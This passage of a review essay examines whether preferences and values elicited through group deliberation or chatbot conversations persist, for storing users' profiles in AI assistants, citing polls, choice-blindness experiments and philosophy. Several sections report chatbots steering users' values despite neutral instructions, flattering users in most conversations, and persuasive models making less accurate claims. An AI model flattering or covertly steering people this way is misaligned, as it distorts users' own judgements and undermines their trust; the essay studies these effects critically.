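Fishkin and colleagues expect considered views to fade as memories weaken, people go back to their usual friends and news sources, and new events offer a more one-sided picture. They argue that this doesn't undermine deliberative polls as a form of public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what a cross-section of the public thinks while the arguments are fresh and to treat that as a recommendation.

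This is a good reply, because a council deciding whether to build a tram line needs its citizens' advice only once, when they know most about trams. That advice is no worse if they have forgotten half the figures by the following spring. Fishkin and colleagues accept that fading is a more serious problem for those who hope deliberation will make society as a whole more thoughtful.

It is also a serious problem for a stored personal profile, because an assistant keeps using the profile. For example, a user might decide in March, after an hour's careful thought, that a quiet street matters more to her than a short commute, but mind the commute more again by June. An assistant that still relies on her March answer will show her unsuitable flats all summer.

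The council can also tolerate changes in opinion that would make individual profiles inaccurate. If ten members of its panel drift back towards supporting the tram and ten towards opposing it, the panel's advice stays the same, but 20 personal profiles would be wrong. The panel also represents people who never attended and who aren't each expected to agree with it, whereas a profile is supposed to describe one particular person.

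The reply is still somewhat persuasive when a user reflects just before a single decision, such as whether to accept a job offer by Friday. She may well want to decide while the arguments are fresh. But if she accepts, she will still have the job after the arguments have faded from her mind, much as Wilson's students still had their posters.

Because these polls asked about public policy, they are a limited guide to personal preferences. Few people have a worked-out opinion on ranked-choice voting, so a weekend of information can change their views a good deal. Most people know their own commute from years of experience, and no panel of experts can tell someone how much she would miss living near her sister. However, no television campaign tries to reverse a change in her taste in sofas, as one might with a policy opinion. Personal preferences might therefore shift less than policy opinions,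 but more of the shift might last. The polls can't show whether this happens.

They provide even less evidence about value priorities. The most relevant result concerns support for making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so, a goal the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab calls "value-laden". That support was still ten points above its starting level after three months. But someone can support that goal more strongly without ranking it any higher relative to competing goals.

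### Facts, arguments or the other people in the room

A deliberative poll combines facts, arguments and discussion with other people, so any of these could change participants' opinions. Randomly varying one at a time would help to separate their effects. Some researchers do something similar in ordinary surveys by randomly varying how a question frames an issue. Smets and Isernia cite Jackman and Sniderman (2006) as an example.

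Smets and Isernia, in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, compared three explanations of attitude change using EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held around the time of the 2009 European Parliament elections. The first is that people mainly take cues from parties and the media, in which case how closely they follow politics should matter. The second is that they interpret new material in light of a general outlook they already have. The third is that they change their minds because they have learned facts and heard good arguments. Smets and Isernia surveyed participants four times and compared them with people the organisers had not invited.

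People's existing outlook was by far the best predictor of their opinions, and how much they knew made very little difference. The effect of deliberation depended on the issue. On the EU and climate change, which Smets and Isernia regard as fairly technical, participants' views became more nuanced. On immigration, a more emotive subject, deliberation strengthened the link between their opinions and their existing outlook.

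Some of this pattern may come from how outlook and knowledge were measured. The measure of people's outlook on immigration included questions about whether it increases crime and whether illegal immigrants should have access to health care. The answers are very likely to match people's views on the cultural and economic threat from immigration. The knowledge measure had only six questions, some of them very specific, which makes it a crude test of whether learning changes minds.

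The EuroPolis finding on immigration can be consistent with the Dallas poll, where opinions shifted most on immigration, because a group can move to the left on average while each member's opinion becomes easier to predict from their general outlook. The questions in the two polls also differed. Dallas participants rated policies, while the EuroPolis questions were mostly about what immigrants contribute and which of them a country should admit.

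A study of two much larger online polls looks at changes that averages miss. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured what they call opinion mixing. Suppose Anna rates a proposal 3 and Ben rates it 6. After a discussion, Anna rates it 7 and Ben 5, so the two of them have swapped places. Goyal and colleagues checked every pair of participants in this way. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who swap:

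tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

If everyone moves up by two points, nobody swaps and tau stays at 1.

The polls, run with the technology company Meta in 2022 and 2023, dealt with virtual worlds and generative AI. Goyal and colleagues report that the organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the surveys. Those who deliberated changed places more than the control group did on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

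The difference was consistent but small. On a typical question in the first poll, tau was 0.25 for the people who deliberated and 0.30 for the controls, so about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65 per cent in the control group. Random answers would give 50 per cent. Most of the reshuffling therefore also happened among the controls, who had simply answered the same questions twice.

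Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing may reflect real reconsideration, since people who only drifted towards the middle together would stay in the same order. But more erratic answers would also produce more mixing. A third survey could help distinguish these explanations, because people who had really reconsidered should keep their new places.

To find out what changes people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues studied discussions at a 2021 event with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements on how far each one supported the proposal, how well it was justified and whether it added anything new. In groups that voiced more support for a proposal, members' opinions moved further in its favour. A group whose statements averaged 1.5 on the 0 to 2 support scale ended up about 0.8 points more favourable on the 0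 to 10 opinion scale than a group that averaged a neutral 1.

If people changed their minds while reading the briefing, what they said in the discussion might have been a result of that change rather than its cause. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at participants who had said nothing about the proposal. These participants' opinions also moved in the direction of what others had said, by about three-quarters as much. The briefing alone is unlikely to explain this, because the organisers assigned people to groups at random and used the same briefing materials for all of them, but some unmeasured difference between the groups still could.

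Support from the group was associated with larger shifts when speakers backed it up, while new ideas made no detectable difference. This suggests that people respond to reasons as well as to how many others agree. But the score for backing up a statement measured whether it included examples or anecdotes, so the result may reflect the effect of a good story more than the quality of an argument.

Whatever the mechanism, two people with the same starting opinion and the same briefing could leave with different considered views because they had sat in different groups. These differences largely cancel out in a public consultation with a hundred groups, but they would remain in a personal profile. If someone's view changed because of the people in her group, the new view might also weaken after she left them. Boulianne and colleagues mention this possibility, citing earlier Danish research that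 suggested a temporary bandwagon effect. The Danish participants, who had discussed whether to adopt the euro, later moved partway back toward their original opinions but kept much of what they had learned.

### Whether people notice the change

A simpler way to detect a change is to ask people whether they changed their minds. Researchers tried this at two events in Finland, where 135 people discussed nuclear power in 2006 and 207 discussed immigration in 2012. Participants answered detailed questions on the subject before and after the discussion, and also said whether their position had changed. About 78 per cent at the first event and 72 per cent at the second said it had not.

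Participants' reports of whether their opinions had changed bore little relation to how their answers had moved. People were most likely to report a change when they had switched sides, but the correlation between switching and reporting a change was only about 0.2 at each event. People whose opinions had become more extreme were more likely than others to say that nothing had changed. Discussing immigration with people who disagreed, rather than with like-minded people, made no clear difference to how accurately participants judged their own change.

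Some of them may have been right. People's answers vary a good deal from one survey to the next, so some of the changes the researchers counted were probably noise. Someone who goes from opposing a power station to opposing it strongly could also reasonably say that her position is the same. But that answer would mislead an assistant that has to weigh her opposition against something else she wants. To detect the change, the assistant would need to have asked her the same question before the discussion.

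## Using an AI to prompt the reflection

A user who discusses a decision with a chatbot has no group to conform to, which avoids one problem with group discussion. But the chatbot still takes half the turns. Designers often try to limit its influence by telling it to help the user think without recommending anything. Experiments published in 2026 found that chatbots can change people's answers despite such instructions. The only one that measured value priorities found that the difference from a control group had almost disappeared within minutes.

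### Advice for a stranger

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied 200 adults in the United States over three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. In another, a young man wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a man who provides most of the care for a younger sibling has signed a tenancy agreement two hours away. In all three, the person's own plans conflicted with obligations to others.

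In the second round, the only one that involved AI, 150 participants chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, before writing their advice. They could move on after sending five messages, and the chat ended after ten minutes. All three chatbots had the same instructions, which described a "thinking partner", named no values and forbade the chatbot to recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every chat opened with the same prewritten question about the main things worth weighing, so that the chatbot couldn't begin by agreeing with the participant. The remaining 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that was based on answers from the same three models and restated considerations already in the dilemma.

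The questionnaire describes imaginary people and asks how similar each one is to the participant, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues divided its 57 descriptions into three sets of 19, so nobody rated the same description twice. The ratings give scores for four broad kinds of value: openness to change, self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). The main outcome was how far personal goals outranked social ones:

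personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

Suppose a woman scores 4.3 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.4 for self-transcendence. Her personal focus is −0.34, so social goals come first. If openness to change then rises to 4.5 and self-enhancement to 4.1, her personal focus becomes +0.03. Personal goals now narrowly come first, although she cares about other people as much as before.

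### What moved and what came back

The average participant in the chat groups changed in much the same way. These are the immediate shifts.

| Chatbot | Immediate shift in personal focus | Shift in standard deviations | Median length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 | 151 words |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 | 191 words |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 | 87 words |

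Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Participants' reported concern for others (self-transcendence) fell by at most 0.2 points, before adjusting for how generously they rated everything. All the groups had started with social goals slightly ahead of personal ones, but after the chat the three chat groups put personal goals ahead. An assistant that recorded only which kind of goal came first would have stored opposite rankings for the average user before and after the chat.

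In the third round, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the chat groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. Even if the +0.08 belongs to the chatbot with the smallest immediate shift, only about 27 per cent of that shift remained.

However, the participants had gone back less than this suggests. Between the second and third rounds, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chat groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group, so the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing between them. The chat groups' value profiles were still about 60 per cent as far from their first answers as they had been just after the chat.

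Whether to count that as lasting depends on why the control group moved. If writing advice three times gradually makes people favour personal goals, subtracting the control group's rise is correct. But the control group had also read AI text, and if that text had a slow effect of its own, subtracting the rise hides some of the AI's influence. A fourth group that never encountered AI would have helped settle this.

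The near-zero differences are also imprecise. The study's reported precision implies a margin of error of about ±0.26 points for each chatbot, so a remaining shift of 0.3 points is possible for one of them. A shift that large is less likely for all three, since all three estimates were close to zero.

One difference appeared only in the third round, when the typical distance between a participant's value profile and the group average had fallen by 8 to 22 per cent in the chat groups and risen by about 12 per cent in the control group. People in the chat groups had become more alike in how sharply they separated the values they cared about from the rest, but they had not come to share the same ranking of values. The result was clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but borderline for Claude, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

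Participants rated the chatbot on likeability, intelligence, trust and other qualities, but these ratings together explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people moved, which could easily be chance. Measurement error may partly explain this, because each round used different questions and a score based on 19 of them is fairly noisy for one person. But the control group, who had only read a fixed text, rated the AI almost as favourably as the people who had chatted with it. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings to detect steering would probably miss it.

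### What the last round can and cannot tell

The third round took about six minutes, and the median session lasted 28.8 minutes. By the next morning, the answers may have drifted further or moved partway back.

The earlier preference may have returned because the third round changed the subject, so nobody went back to the dilemma they had discussed with the chatbot. The shift may have faded, or it may have stayed attached to that subject, in which case it would have reappeared if the job offer had come up again. These possibilities have very different consequences for an assistant that stores preferences by subject. Bringing back the second dilemma a week later would help tell them apart.

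Rahman and colleagues favour fading as the explanation. They think the chat temporarily made some values more prominent, much as a recently used idea influences the next judgement before its effect weakens. Wilson explains the poster experiment in a similar way, saying that students chose according to reasons that had just come to mind.

The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone with a job offer of her own has probably thought about it for days, so a ten-minute chat might hardly affect her. But she might also talk for longer, reveal more and come back the next evening. Rahman and colleagues suggest that personal involvement could make the effect larger or longer-lasting, but they did not test this.

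The researchers also suggest that the direction of the shift may reflect the models' own leanings. Earlier studies have found that the answers of commercial language models resemble those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, which give relatively high priority to personal goals. Models from three companies moved people the same way, which gives this explanation some support. But the dilemmas could also explain the shift. In each one, the person asking for advice is the person whose plans are at risk, and everyone else appears only through his account. Spending a few more minutes on his problem might make anyone more sympathetic to his plans, whatever the chatbot's leanings.

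The chat groups' second round took 12 to 14 minutes, compared with nine for the control group. Part of the shift could come from the extra thinking time, which participants might equally have spent with a pen and paper.

Still, the answers given straight after the chat are not safe to store. Whatever caused the shift, it was temporary, so an assistant that recorded value priorities at that moment would have overstated how much the average user cared about achievement and power by the end of the next task.

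### Neutral questions about public issues

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, separated the effect of a chatbot from that of simply being prompted to think. In the experiment, 1,173 people in the United States each rated one of three policies on a seven-point scale: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped them state their view, distinguish what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others did the same exercises in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it in a group of three, and rated it once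 more.

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

In the video group, 17.4 per cent of people changed their ratings, which reflects response instability. That is more than half the share in the chatbot group. The chatbot still changed more people's ratings than the written exercises did, though both covered the same material. Written reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

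By the end of the group discussion, the three groups had moved by about the same amount, and the direction did not differ between them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is reasonable evidence for these policies, but an assistant's user would not normally go on to debate her answer with two strangers. An assistant would store the answer she gave right after the chat, when the chatbot group had moved furthest. The experiment took about half an hour, so it can't show which group's ratings would have lasted.

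A chatbot with no assigned opinion can also pull people in one direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied 616 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model, for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. A control group recorded their views without any AI.

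When the chatbot had no assigned stance, people moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, relative to the control group. People moved about as far the other way (0.38 points) when the chatbot was told to argue that feminism had gone too far. The movement was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model's apparent leaning.

This chatbot was less restricted than the one in Rahman's experiment. Its instructions assigned it no stance but did not forbid it to argue for one. In 73 per cent of the conversations without an assigned stance, it introduced facts or examples that the user had not mentioned. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift to leanings the model acquired in training, but they accept that arguments on one side may simply be easier to find and that people may have felt some social pressure to agree with feminism.

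They also found flattery and reluctance to challenge the user in 98 per cent of these conversations. Across all the chatbot groups, this behaviour was associated with a stronger feeling among users that the chatbot agreed with them, but not with larger changes of opinion. Users may therefore feel that a chatbot agrees with them while it moves them away from their original view.

### How a neutral prompter can steer

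A chatbot that never recommends anything still chooses which considerations to raise. If it asks someone with a job offer about salary, promotion and regret, and mentions her partner once, it has raised three considerations about herself and one about him. She can disagree with any of them, but they are what she has in mind when she answers the questionnaire.

This matters more when every user gets much the same selection. In Rahman's experiment, a chatbot's replies to different people about the same dilemma had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88 to 0.90, on a measure where identical texts score 1. The participants' own messages scored only 0.49 to 0.56. The similarity of the replies may explain why 150 separate conversations pushed in one direction.

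The order of considerations could also affect people's answers. Kahneman's informal questions about lost theatre tickets suggest that what people think about first can change what they say next. A chatbot that asks "What would the job do for your career?" before asking about the partner may get a different answer from one that asks about the partner first. None of the chatbot experiments described here varied the order, so this remains a reasonable guess. It would be easy to test, since software can shuffle the considerations for each user.

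There is only weak evidence that a chatbot influences people more when it writes more. In Rahman's experiment, people who received more words from the chatbot did not shift further. But the total word count may be the wrong measure. A long reply that gives equal space to the career and the partner should tilt the balance less than a short one about the career alone. Rahman and colleagues measured how many words people received and how closely their advice resembled the chatbot's messages, neither of which shows how the chatbot divided its space between personal and social considerations.

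They did find that people repeated the chatbot's words. To account for words anyone would use about the same dilemma, they compared each person's advice with the chatbot's messages from that person's own chat and from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of a person's distinct content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own chat. People picked up single words and ideas rather than copying passages, since the longest shared run averaged fewer than two content words.

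Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who tailor a message to an audience later remember and judge its subject in line with what they wrote. In the experiment, people wrote their advice just before rating their values, so words borrowed from the conversation could have influenced the ratings. But people who borrowed more did not shift their priorities more. The borrowing shows that the conversation affected people's reasoning, but not that it caused the change in priorities.

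A tool that only asks questions avoids supplying facts, but it still has to decide what to ask next. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built one for people facing major decisions in their own lives. The user first writes down her thoughts without help. The software sorts them into internal thoughts (such as feelings and values), external ones (such as facts, practical limits and other people), thoughts about past experience, and a remainder. It then scores how much attention each category has received:

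attention to a category = number of separate thoughts + number of elaborations on them

Suppose a woman who may move abroad for work writes three thoughts about money, with two explanations, and one thought about missing her sister. This gives her an external score of 5 and an internal score of 1, and she has said nothing about past experience. The tool might broaden her thinking by asking how an earlier move went, or deepen it by asking more about her sister. It avoids suggesting solutions, and it becomes less likely to return to a thought she has shown little interest in developing.

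Tarvirdians and colleagues compared this tool with a simpler one in a study of 128 people. Both tools used the same language model and had the same general goals, but the simpler one kept no tally of the user's thoughts, and its users all drifted towards analytical language. So a general instruction to help people reflect can favour one style of thinking without anyone intending it. The tally makes the choice of questions deliberate, but choosing them this way assumes that a neglected category deserves more attention. The woman may have left out past experience because her last move was 20 years ago and has no bearing on this one. The study measured people's language and how supportive they found the tool, so it can't show whether either tool changed what they wanted.

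Follow-up questions can also favour preferences that are easy to explain. *PreCare* (2025) describes an assistant for people planning the medical care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Its designers recommend having the language model grade each answer and ask for more until the answer is detailed enough. There is a good case for this in medical planning, where a doctor may have to interpret "no heroics". With matters of taste, this method risks repeating the problem with the posters, because the assistant will keep asking until the user gives a reason that is easy to put into words.

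### How a dialogue becomes a reward model

Blair and colleagues designed a dialogue about respectful apple-picking that produces a personal reward model, a program that evaluates new cases as the user would. Developers can use this model to train an AI system to act in ways the user approves of.

The software sorts a large collection of examples into clusters and shows the user a typical example from each to comment on. If discussing the language model's suggestions changes her view, she goes back over the examples.

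Next, the language model looks through a second collection and estimates how likely she is to call each example respectful. It picks the one it is least sure about, using a simple measure:

uncertainty = 1 − the difference between the two probabilities

If the model assigns an example a 55 per cent chance of being respectful and 45 per cent of being disrespectful, its uncertainty is 0.9. At 95 and 5 per cent, it is 0.1. The user judges the uncertain example and explains her answer. The system can repeat this until no example is very uncertain, although everyone in the studies completed only one round to save time.

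The reward model needs no further training. It works directly from the transcript, so later judgements depend on a record that includes all of the software's suggestions and the user's replies.

Blair and colleagues compared it with a version that received the user's explanations of examples chosen in the same way but skipped the discussion of what mattered and why. In the first study, with 21 participants, balanced accuracy was 68 per cent with the discussion and 59 per cent without it. This measure gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. Accuracy was 65 per cent with the discussion and 53 per cent without it, but with so few people the true gain could be from 4 to 27 points.

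A conventional program that learned only from 30 labelled cases per person did worse than the dialogue system in the first study (59 per cent on respect) and better in the second (79 per cent on the car dilemmas). The dialogue system needed only four examples in the first study and six in the second. For some questions, then, 30 quick judgements may predict a person's answers better than reflection on a handful of cases, and she doesn't have to explain anything.

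The way the studies measured accuracy may also overstate the benefit of the dialogue. In interviews, several participants in the first study described revising or widening their idea of respect after seeing the software's suggestions, and they labelled the test cases only afterwards. Suppose the software suggests that collecting rubbish before picking apples might be a sign of respect, and a user who had never thought of this agrees. Both her labels and the transcript given to the reward model will then reflect the idea. The version without the discussion has no record of it and will get those cases wrong. Part of the nine-point gain could therefore come from predicting a change that the dialogue had caused.

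That would be fine if she kept the new idea of respect. Seven of the 21 participants went back over the examples, so at least some views were still changing during the session. But nobody labelled the cases again later. Comparing the reward model with labels collected before the dialogue and a week after it would show how much of the gain came from understanding the user and how much from changing her mind.

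### Asking again on another day

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested a non-directive chatbot and asked people about the same preferences or values again on a later day. The closest, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), retested people after two weeks, but used a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements. The comparison chatbot changed nothing, but it avoided moral questions altogether, so the study does not show what happens when a neutral chatbot discusses the dilemma itself.

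Another approach skips the reflection and spreads the conversation over several weeks. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people talked about their plans, friends and work with a chatbot called Day, which did not ask them what their values were. They averaged eight to nine sessions over about 24 days and covered some 110 topics. The researchers then had software infer each person's values from the conversations, and used the full 57-item version of the questionnaire from Rahman's experiment as a baseline.

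With this much material, one bad day at work should affect the profile less than it would in a single interview. But the chatbot still influences casual conversations, because Day also had instructions to bring up new topics. If a chatbot tends to steer conversations towards ambition, a month of chats will even out the user's moods but not that tendency.

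## Whether a lasting change is the person's own

A user who gives the same new answer a month after talking to an assistant has shown high retention, but mistakes can last too. In some experiments, researchers misled people about their own earlier answers, and part of the resulting change remained a week later. In others, researchers pushed people's values or beliefs in one direction, and the effects lasted for weeks. A system that treated every lasting answer as a settled preference would also store these changes.

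### The card trick

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden borrowed a technique from close-up magic. The experimenter shows a participant photographs of two faces for four seconds. Hidden behind each photograph is a second card showing the other face. She lays the photographs face down, and the participant points to the face they find more attractive. In some rounds, she slides over the hidden card, which shows the face they rejected, and sweeps the photograph they chose into her lap. The participant picks up the card and explains why they chose that face.

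Most people don't notice when the option they chose is swapped for another. Failing to notice, and then giving reasons for choosing the option they were handed, is called choice blindness.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Eighty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. Participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. The researchers excluded these and compared 163 explanations of undetected swaps with 228 explanations of real choices. They counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, emotional words and several signs that other researchers use to detect lying.

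They found only two differences, both among people whom the experimenter had encouraged to talk for up to a minute. Explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9 against 7.8 per cent of words) and more positive adjectives (4.7 against 3.7 per cent). Neither difference would be statistically significant after the usual correction for making so many comparisons, and neither appeared in an earlier set of explanations. The same word counts showed more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so the method could detect differences.

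The explanations could be similar because people were describing the photograph in their hand, so the similarity doesn't show that people also make up their reasons for real choices. One participant, holding a photograph of a woman they had rejected, said that she reminded them of a good friend, which may well have been true. Still, a fluent and specific reason is poor evidence that someone made the choice they are explaining. That matters for a system such as Blair and colleagues', which relies on the user's explanations.

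### Coming to like the swapped face

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a swap affects later choices. Forty people, most of them students, went through the card trick and then chose between the same pairs again without swaps. When people had received the face they pointed to, they chose it again 93 per cent of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face only 57 per cent of the time, or 44 per cent if they had not noticed the swap. At the end, they rated every face separately from 1 to 10. The rejected faces averaged 5.2 if the experimenter had passed them off as the person's choice and 4.6 if she had not.

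People might have grown to like a face because they had looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, also with 40 people, half went through the card trick. The experimenter openly handed the other half some of the faces they had rejected and asked them to look at each for ten seconds. People later stuck to their original choice 62 per cent of the time after a swap and 78 per cent of the time after openly looking at the rejected face. But people who looked at the face they had chosen stuck to it 88 per cent of the time. The difference between 78 and 88 per cent could be due to chance, but extra viewing might still explain part of the effect.

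Both experiments took place in a single session. In a similar study of faces by Taya and colleagues, the shift had disappeared after a week.

Another kind of trick had a much longer effect. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations they had rated equally. The experimenters told them the names would flash on the screen too quickly to read, but showed only nonsense symbols. People were then told which destination they had "chosen", and they rated it more highly than before. A follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. People had no clear preference between the destinations beforehand, so the trick probably did them little harm. But a system that checked only whether a preference lasted would have recorded some of these as settled, even though people had never actually chosen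 between the destinations.

### Political answers people never gave

People should be harder to mislead about their politics. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested this in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 statements about Swedish policy on a scale from 0 to 100. One was that the state should take over schools from local councils.

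The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree. Everyone read the answers aloud and said what each one meant, and half the participants also explained why they held each view. All participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. The researchers told them about the altered answers only after the last rating.

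The first three rows of this table compare all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the unaltered ones. The remaining shift and retention follow from the published estimates.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift towards the false answer, in points | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Remaining shift after a week, in points | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Retention | 36% | 60% |
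| Altered answers people had accepted: now on the false side, minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| The same, a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: now on the opposite side, a week later | 12% | 17% |

The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the unaltered ones are a fair comparison for the first three rows. The last three rows are less reliable because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had felt less sure about, and they might have changed some of those anyway.

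The false answers persisted at least as well as the views people formed in Dallas, although the Dallas participants had ten months to return to their earlier views. Retention alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the balanced briefing to the procedure that used false answers.

Explaining a false answer seemed to make its effect last. Across both experiments, people who had accepted an altered answer and explained it were about 30 points from their original view a few minutes later, and still about 20 points away after a week. People who had only read the answer aloud were about 20 points away after a few minutes and about 10 after a week.

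However, in both experiments the people who gave explanations corrected somewhat more of the alterations. The false answers they accepted may have been on the issues they cared about least. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining made no significant difference to the shift, and people who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted did not shift more. So the evidence that false answers can last is stronger than the evidence that explaining them makes them last.

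An assistant could make the same mistake by accident. Suppose a user says she would rather live near the sea than in town, and the assistant's summary reverses her preference. If it later asks her why she prefers the town, she may think of the theatres and her friends, and begin to agree. The transcript would then contain her own reasons for preferring the town, making the error harder to spot. She is more likely to catch it if she feels strongly about the sea, since people in Strandberg's experiments corrected more of the answers they had felt confident about.

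### When someone intends the change

Researchers have also tried to change people's values without misleading them. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, by Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles. They conclude that experiments can change how important people say a value is, where it ranks among their other values, or both. Rahman and colleagues describe the effects in that review as small to medium. Most of the experiments used university students, and the review excluded unpublished work, so it may have missed some failed attempts.

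Russo and colleagues distinguish temporary from long-term changes in values. In a temporary change, an event brings a value to mind and raises its rating for a while. In a long-term change, which is more likely when the events are gradual and repeated, the person builds a new way of seeing things that affects what she notices and does. On this account, a value that keeps its new rating has become part of how she thinks, which may seem enough to make it hers. The review also calls these changes "voluntary", although the experimenters generally decided which values to work on.

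In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates. Some students did a half-hour exercise on the importance of helping others, which included persuading themselves of it, while a control group did exercises on how flexible personality is. The first group came to rate helping and caring for others as more important, both in the United States and in Israel, where the students also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the increase lasted for at least four weeks.

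A student who has thought of her own arguments for kindness can fairly say that nobody tricked her. But the researchers assigned her to argue for kindness, and in the other group she might have kept her old priorities. No group argued for ambition, so the experiments don't show whether the same students could have shifted toward ambition for just as long.

AI systems can have lasting effects too. Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral judgements, and a five-minute chat with it did so for two weeks. According to Rahman and colleagues, participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. They therefore had little reason to suspect its influence from their impressions of it.

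In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against that evidence over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

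*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people. A little more than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later. But the methods that made the AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a view that lasts a month could rest on good evidence or on an invented statistic.

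### Why an informed answer should count for more

If the fact that a considered preference lasts is not enough to justify replacing the person's first answer with it, we need another reason. One possibility is that the person now knows more.

The philosopher Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information available, at appropriate times. Nobody may influence the person with their prestige, loaded language or rewards. If someone dreads dogs because one bit her as a child, Brandt would call her fear irrational if it would disappear once she had properly taken in how rarely dogs bite.

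Peter Railton proposed a related account in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He asks what a fully informed version of someone would want her actual, less informed self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself, because the two have different needs. A person who knew every street in Rome would have no use for a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one.

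In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to have clear fluids instead. The informed answer should count for more here because Lonnie wants the milk in order to feel better. An assistant corrects the same sort of mistake when it tells a user that the station beside her favourite flat has no trains to her office.

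Preferring the informed answer is harder to justify when reflection changes someone's aims, such as how much she cares about success. David Enoch makes this argument in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We normally trust a better-placed observer because there is a fact to observe, as when we check the time on a working clock. But if something is good for a person only because she would want it, there is no independent fact for her informed self to get right.

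David Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information makes people's desires fit the real options. Someone who wants to be a scientist because she imagines a life of discoveries, with no grant applications, has a preference about a job that doesn't exist. Learning what scientists do gives her a preference about the real job. This is a persuasive reason to give people accurate information, but it doesn't justify every change that happens during guided reflection, such as one caused by a charming interviewer.

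### The same facts in a different order

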